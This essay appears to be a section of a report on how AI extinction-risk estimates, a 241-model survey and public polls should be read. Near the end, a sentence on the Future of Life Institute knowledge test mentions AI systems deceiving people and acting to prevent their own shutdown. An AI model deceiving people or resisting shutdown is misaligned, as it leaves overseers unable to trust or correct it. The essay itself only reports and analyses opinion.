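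### What lists of p(doom) figures leave out

Several articles about Hubinger list his figure alongside other people's. Shendruk defined p(doom) as the probability of extinction and listed Dario Amodei's as 10 to 25%. But Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. The table includes Amodei's figure with others of similar size. Its two estimates from Toby Ord come from an AI Impacts list that records what each estimate refers to.

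| Whose estimate | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None |
| Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | None |
| Ord | 20% | Humanity doesn't survive in control of its future | None | Something smarter than humans is created this century |
| Median AI researcher, 2024 | 10% | Extinction or a similar loss of power | None | None |
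| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None |

Hubinger's estimate is for a worse outcome than Ord's and a deadline more than eighty years earlier, but a list with one column of percentages would put both of them and the median researcher at about the same level of worry. One person could also appear at very different points on the list, depending on which estimate was used. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* describes an anonymous researcher who puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the chance of permanent disempowerment at 85%.

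Converting each figure to a yearly risk would remove some of the confusion about deadlines. Hubinger's 10% is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100. But if the risk is constant over each period, his estimate comes to about 1% a year and theirs to about 0.005%, which makes his more than 200 times as high. As Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* points out, the AI researchers' 10% can't be converted, because their survey set no date.

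PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, ranks estimates from individuals, surveys and superforecasters in a single list. The same list includes the risks of one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a year of weekly BASE jumping, and a shark attack in a given year. These comparisons help people grasp the size of a number, but they also make guesses look like the same kind of fact as the one-in-six chance in Russian roulette, which anyone can check by counting the chambers. An earlier version of the page, *List of p(doom) values*, warned that people define doom differently and often give no time horizon.

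Some entries may not have started as numbers. PauseAI lists Yann LeCun with the comment "less likely than an asteroid", which is probably the source of the figure of less than 0.01% on other lists. Scribner quotes LeCun as calling doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. That comparison allows a far higher figure, since the superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%. Yudkowsky appears on Shendruk's list at more than 95%, although "AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios", in the online supplement to his and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses concern about assigning a p(doom) at all.

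Even a careful list can broaden a claim. A 2019 AI Impacts entry gives the safety researcher Rohin Shah's estimate of the chance that "things with AI do not go well" without extra safety work by people focused on the long-term future. Shah later said that his figure covered only human extinction caused by AI systems working against humans, and that he wouldn't take it too seriously.

Simon Fraser University groups people by whether they think outside controls on AI can be sufficient, and marks those who build or fund the systems. This grouping is more informative than a ranking because people in the same group at least share a reason for their estimates.

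### When many people repeat one estimate

An accurate list of estimates can still mislead if the people on it have influenced one another. Most lists give Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20%, which he lowered from more than 50% to account for other people's views. A reader who averages his figure with the estimates of the people who influenced him counts their opinions twice.

Hinton was deferring, which means moving an estimate towards the views of people one trusts. Suppose Maria studies AI risk for a year and arrives at 10%. Ten colleagues trust her and also say 10%. They add nothing to her evidence, and if she made a mistake, all eleven are wrong. Now suppose David, who has studied the question separately, says 0.1%. In a survey of all twelve, the median would be 10% and the mean 9.2%, while the mean of the two investigators' estimates is about 5%. If the ten colleagues had trusted David instead,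 the survey mean would be 0.9%. The survey result depends on which investigator more people trust, even though the evidence is the same in both cases.

Deference can also hide disagreement. If one researcher privately thinks the risk is 50% and another thinks it is 2%, and each moves halfway towards the other, both will say 26% and appear to agree. Hanania writes that people can generally trust experts when they reach a consensus, but a consensus deserves that trust only if enough of the experts looked at the evidence for themselves.

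The September statements overlapped in a similar way. Chen described Hubinger as corroborating Coxon's warning from inside the company. Hubinger did corroborate Coxon's account of what AI developers believe, but he is one of those developers, so Coxon's account already included his fear. The news reports also overlapped. A GDN Online story opens with the same text that Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) credits to the BBC, so someone who saw both had read the same report twice.

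Axios argues that insiders deserve to be taken seriously because they see models before the public does. That is a good reason to listen to one insider, but a weaker reason to count the opinions of several insiders at the same company separately, since they have seen the same models.

Deferring to people who know more is usually sensible for an individual. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to worry more about climate change than about AI, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He also decided to think the question through himself. It would therefore be a mistake to count every member of the panel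 as a worried mathematician. People could help avoid double counting by reporting two figures, as Hinton did, one for what they think on their own and one for what they think after listening to others.

### The question put to 241 language models

Language models learn from what people have written, so they may repeat existing estimates more than any person does. In November 2026, Kauk put the general version of the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers surveyed in 2023.

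Part of this difference comes from the method. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which removes some of the variation, whereas each researcher answered once. Judging by Kauk's figures for how much a model's answers vary, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 percentage points instead of 4.6. The researchers' standard deviation was 23 points, so the models would still agree much more closely.

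The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk counted these mentions by searching for particular words, so the share is only a rough guide to how much the models relied on such sources. A model can repeat a survey's findings without mentioning the survey, or write that experts disagree without using their figures. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are not independent judgements. They plausibly reflect an average of human writing, modified by how developers train the models, and may convey "a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans".

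The models do not seem to be copying one survey result. About half of them came out before March 2026, when the latest published median from AI researchers was 5%, and newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones. But they may have learned from the literature on AI safety, since their answers look more like it than like the opinions of AI researchers in general. In 88% of answers the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of catastrophe, and they almost never chose malicious use. When Cybernews asked AI researchers a different question, about the greatest danger of the next ten years, the most common answer was misuse by people.

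More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price is a rough sign of capability, so Kauk considers whether the estimates of better models might reflect some information about their own abilities. The study can't show that they do, and more capable models might just be better at reproducing what worried experts write.

Kauk used only one English prompt, and the answers might change with the question. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. This is compatible with Kauk's 10%, which has no deadline and includes a loss of human power without mass deaths, but either number could appear in a headline about what AI "thinks".

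Someone who asks five chatbots for their p(doom) will probably get five answers near 10% and may feel she has consulted five sources. If she publishes the result, developers may train later models on it. Kauk suggests testing whether models would still give such answers if developers left published estimates out of their training data. If the answers then varied widely, that would mean models now agree mostly because they repeat published estimates. If the answers stayed near 10%, the models would have to be getting the figure from something else, perhaps the arguments about AI risk still in their training data.

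## What the public believes and how firmly

Kauk's language models gave similar answers partly because they were trained on the same writing about AI risk. Most people have read little of that writing, yet many also tell pollsters that AI could end in disaster. The most quoted figure comes from Yahoo/YouGov (2025), a survey of 1,770 US adults between 23 and 27 October 2025. Respondents rated how likely each of five predictions about AI was to "come true at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose "very likely" and 34% "somewhat likely". The pollster reports the total as 53% because of rounding. Another 32% chose "not very likely" and 14% "not likely at all".

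### Polls after the September warnings

Pollsters returned to the subject in September 2026, after Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could kill everyone. The British firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news site Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity: 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

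Public First also surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, says that between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, depending on the country, while between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or didn't exist. Across these five countries and the United States, an average of 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with 17% of Americans.

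Many people were worried about this before these warnings. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reports that 36% of 1,110 adults said the same in a YouGov survey in late 2024. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of 1,509 adults were concerned about a related danger in the summer of 2025.

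| Date of US poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 36% |
| Jul–Aug 2025 | Concerned about "AI dominating humans" | 69% |
| Oct 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity at some point | 53% |
| Mid-Sep 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
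| Late Sep 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

### How the question changes the answer

Much of the variation in the table probably comes from differences between the questions. Verasight's 69% combines the top three of four levels of concern, from "somewhat" to "extremely". Only 41% were very or extremely concerned. Politico's 63% would fall to 37% without the people who saw a moderate risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well call that a moderate risk, given what is at stake, but would probably not call extinction "somewhat likely". The blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) is therefore wrong to suggest that belief rose from 53% in October 2025 to 63% in September 2026 because of the warnings.

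Repeating a question word for word is a better way to measure change. An earlier survey by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September. Most of that rise came before the warnings, though a question about daily life might not capture a change in fear of extinction.

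Answers also depend on the deadline in the question. The Yahoo/YouGov question had none, so someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in the year 3000 could truthfully call it very likely. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and estimated that 9% of the public thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

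Some questions also include a condition. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". This is weak evidence about the overall risk, and significant harm can be far less severe than extinction.

Ezra Karger's experiment with "1 in X" answers showed that asking people for a number can change their answers even more. The public members of the LEAP panel gave a median of 35% for a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050. That is hard to reconcile with a majority expecting AI to destroy humanity, unless most of that majority expect it much later or don't mean "likely" literally.

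AI also alarms people less when they compare it with other dangers. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that only 4% of Americans considered it the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. More recently, YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes from a list. Between 9% and 16% included robots or AI, and between 53% and 65% included nuclear war. These rankings show only that people worry more about something else, since a person can believe that AI will probably destroy humanity and still think nuclear war will probably do it first.

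AI ranks higher when the question covers AI development in general. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. AI development came ahead of immigration and energy security, but many respondents may have been thinking of their jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

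Few polls show whether people would mention AI without prompting. SmarterArticles points out that AI was not among the 16 national problems in a Gallup survey of March 2026, but Gallup wrote the list, so respondents could not choose AI. An open question, such as Gallup's regular one about the most important problem facing the country, would be a fairer test. The figure would probably be low, since even among AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words.

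### Answers made up on the spot

People will answer questions on subjects they have never thought about. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975", and roughly a third gave an opinion.

The political scientist Philip Converse had found signs of the same habit on real issues. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, a person's answer in one interview did little to predict their answer in the next. The 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 answers.

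Suppose the correlation between answers two years apart is 0.3. If people gradually change their minds, the correlation over four years should be about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If instead a minority never changes its mind and everyone else answers at random each time, the correlation should stay at 0.3 however long the gap. Converse's data fitted the second pattern, and he concluded that many respondents had no real opinion on such questions.

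Later researchers thought this was too harsh. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions cause much of the instability, because a person with a steady view may choose "somewhat likely" one year and "not very likely" the next. John Zaller suggested in the 1990s that most people have a mix of considerations about an issue and answer based on whichever comes to mind. On this view, their answers are unstable but not random, because they partly reflect what people have been hearing.

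Zaller's account seems to fit public opinion about AI. Ipsos (2026) surveyed people in 32 countries and found that, on average, 52% of those under 35 were nervous about AI and 56% were excited about it. At least 8% must therefore have been both. Someone who is both could sincerely give a gloomy answer after reading about a rogue AI agent and a cheerful one after reading about a new drug.

Researchers can test how firmly people hold an opinion by asking them again, comparing their answers to related questions, or changing the wording. The first test requires tracking each person's answers, but most polls publish only totals. For example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the overall answers from about 1,300 adults in February and March and from a similar number in June and July. Totals can stay about the same even when many people change their answers,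 as would happen if everyone answered by tossing a coin.

The 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll therefore doesn't reveal how many people have a firm view. Perhaps 53% firmly believe that AI will destroy humanity and 47% firmly believe that it won't. But if only 6% firmly believed it, and the other 94% chose at random between the likely and unlikely answers, the result would also be 53%:

6% + 94% ÷ 2 = 53%

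Two-thirds of respondents chose one of the two middle answers, "somewhat likely" or "not very likely", which suggests that many had weak views. They also had no "not sure" option. A question in the same poll about whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative did include that option, and 13% chose it.

Comparing answers within the poll reveals some odd combinations:

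- 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. At least 24% must have said both.
- 53% thought AI would probably destroy humanity, but only 47% expected it to have a mostly negative effect on humanity. At least 6% must therefore have expected destruction without expecting a mostly negative effect.

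The first pair is not strictly contradictory, because people might lose control of a system less intelligent than they are. Some respondents may also call a 30% chance "somewhat likely", so they could consistently give that answer for two mutually exclusive outcomes. But at least some respondents probably agreed with any statement that sounded plausible.

When YouGov asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, 41% were very or somewhat concerned. In 2023, 46% had been concerned about AI alone. The first figure should be higher, because "a technology" also covers nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The surveys took place at different times, so the comparison is rough, but it also suggests that polls partly measure a general distrust of technology.

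These results fit a general unease much better than an estimate. An estimate should depend on the deadline and on how the outcome is defined, and most people have probably never worked one out. But the unease is real, because random answers could not easily explain why more people in each of six countries see a substantial risk than see little or none, or why the share expecting harm in daily life rose by 11 points in a year and then stayed there.

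People who know more may hold firmer views. In the 2024 YouGov survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. The Future of Life Institute tested people's knowledge directly and found that high scorers were more likely to consider the risks a good reason not to develop very advanced AI. However, fewer than half of all respondents correctly judged whether AI can deceive people, and even fewer whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

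### What headlines about extinction do

Critics of the AI safety movement often argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the United States.

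Participants read five headlines with short introductions, except for a control group, which read none. One group read warnings of existential risk, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that each group's headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

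The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The three studies tested 69 hypotheses, so without this correction about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
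|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A change of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 people moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest stay put. Five headlines can therefore make people somewhat more worried about existential risk, but they don't transform opinion. The only sign of distraction is the −0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. In every group, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

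This is good evidence that people can worry more about one danger without worrying less about others. But critics are also concerned about newspaper space, research money and politicians' time, which are all limited. A parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on biased hiring software. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read the headlines, so the effects may have faded within days.

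Warnings that change people's ratings may still not lead them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. In their view, people become more concerned when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work in campaigning and policy, so they know which messages get attention, but they also have a professional interest in the advice they give.

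### Why so much fear leads to so little action

SmarterArticles contrasts the 53% who expect AI to destroy humanity with the popularity of chatbots. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 58% of adults had used one, and 85% of those had found it helpful. But as few as 11% of adults could both expect destruction and have used a chatbot, and only about a fifth of adults used one frequently or every day. Giving up chatbots would also do almost nothing to reduce the risk, so a person can use one without doubting that AI is dangerous.

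Support for regulation looks like better evidence of belief, because people who fear AI should favour it. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. But 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all about human survival, so at least 11% of adults must have supported the standards without sharing that fear. Stating support is also free, and it depends on the choices a pollster offers:

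| Poll | Answers offered include | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, mid-September | Pause development; continue it | 48%; 31% |
| Quinnipiac, late September | Stop until safety can be evaluated; slow down | 30%; 47% |

The Politico poll did not offer slowing AI down as an answer, so many people who wanted that probably chose a pause. Another poll that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans preferred slowing AI down to stopping it.

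Few people have acted on their views about AI beyond answering surveys. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the offices of AI companies in London, in what PauseAI called the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. In a Public First poll in September, about half of British adults said AI development should pause. SmarterArticles argues that if people really held this belief, it would by now have produced large campaign groups and a voting bloc, as happened with smoking in public places and same-sex marriage. But those movements took decades, and people can't vote for a position until a candidate holds it. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Casar presented their bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September 2026, about six weeks before the congressional elections.

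Weak belief explains much of the inaction, but many people may also think the danger is far away. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, only 32% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives, so at least 21% of adults must have thought AI would probably destroy humanity without expecting it to make their own lives worse overall. That makes sense if they expected humanity to be destroyed after their own deaths. The same pattern appears in milder questions. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 US adults (2026), 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% considered it so for the average American.

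Even someone who firmly believes in near-term danger may have little selfish reason to act. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that joining a march would reduce this risk by a billionth of its size. Her own chance of dying would fall by one in ten billion, which is hardly worth an afternoon. Over eight billion people, the same reduction would save 0.8 of a life on average. Most people don't care about strangers as much as themselves, but if she did, she would have an excellent reason to march.

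Trust in AI companies to solve the problem is a less plausible explanation for why people do nothing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. People may still expect governments to step in, or they may feel helpless. Opinion polls can't easily distinguish helplessness from weak belief, because both lead people to express concern without acting. Researchers could distinguish them with an experiment in which they tell a randomly chosen half of participants about real cases where letters from voters changed a law, then invite everyone to write to their representative about AI. If the information greatly increased the number of letters from people who said they feared extinction, helplessness would have been keeping many of them from acting.

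### Whether the parties are dividing

A belief can become a commitment when people treat it as a sign of which side they are on, and in the United States the most likely sides are the political parties. In October 2025, a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found that AI was "not a polarized issue", although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll that month, 57% of Republicans and 48% of Democrats thought AI would probably destroy humanity, and 27% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats called it very likely.

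By September 2026 the difference had apparently reversed. The table compares people by their vote in the 2024 presidential election, which both polls recorded.

| Poll | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: AI will probably destroy humanity | 50% | 55% |
| September 2026: at least a moderate risk that it will | 72% | 61% |
| September 2026: development should pause | 58% | 44% |

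The five-point gap in the first row is small enough to be due to chance. Different wording may also explain part of the reversal, if Democrats are more willing to call something a moderate risk than to call it likely. Politics is also a plausible cause. President Trump had dismissed fears of extinction as a hoax, while Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligence. Irtafax also reports that nearly half of Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

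The parties are further apart on other AI issues. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. About four in ten Republicans were highly concerned. If people come to see concern about AI in general as a Democratic position, the parties could also divide over extinction risk.

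For now, fear of extinction from AI is only weakly linked to party. In the September Politico poll, 17% of each candidate's voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and more Trump voters wanted a pause than wanted development to continue. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined the same forum on AI in Washington that month. Because there are so few activists and the link to party is so weak, most of the public's concern can't yet be a commitment.

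Zaller's work suggests how to tell if that changes. When party leaders disagree about an issue, the voters who follow politics most closely usually divide first, because they hear their leaders most often. If attentive Republicans became much less worried about AI than inattentive ones, while attentive Democrats became more worried, people would probably be taking their view of the risk from their party.
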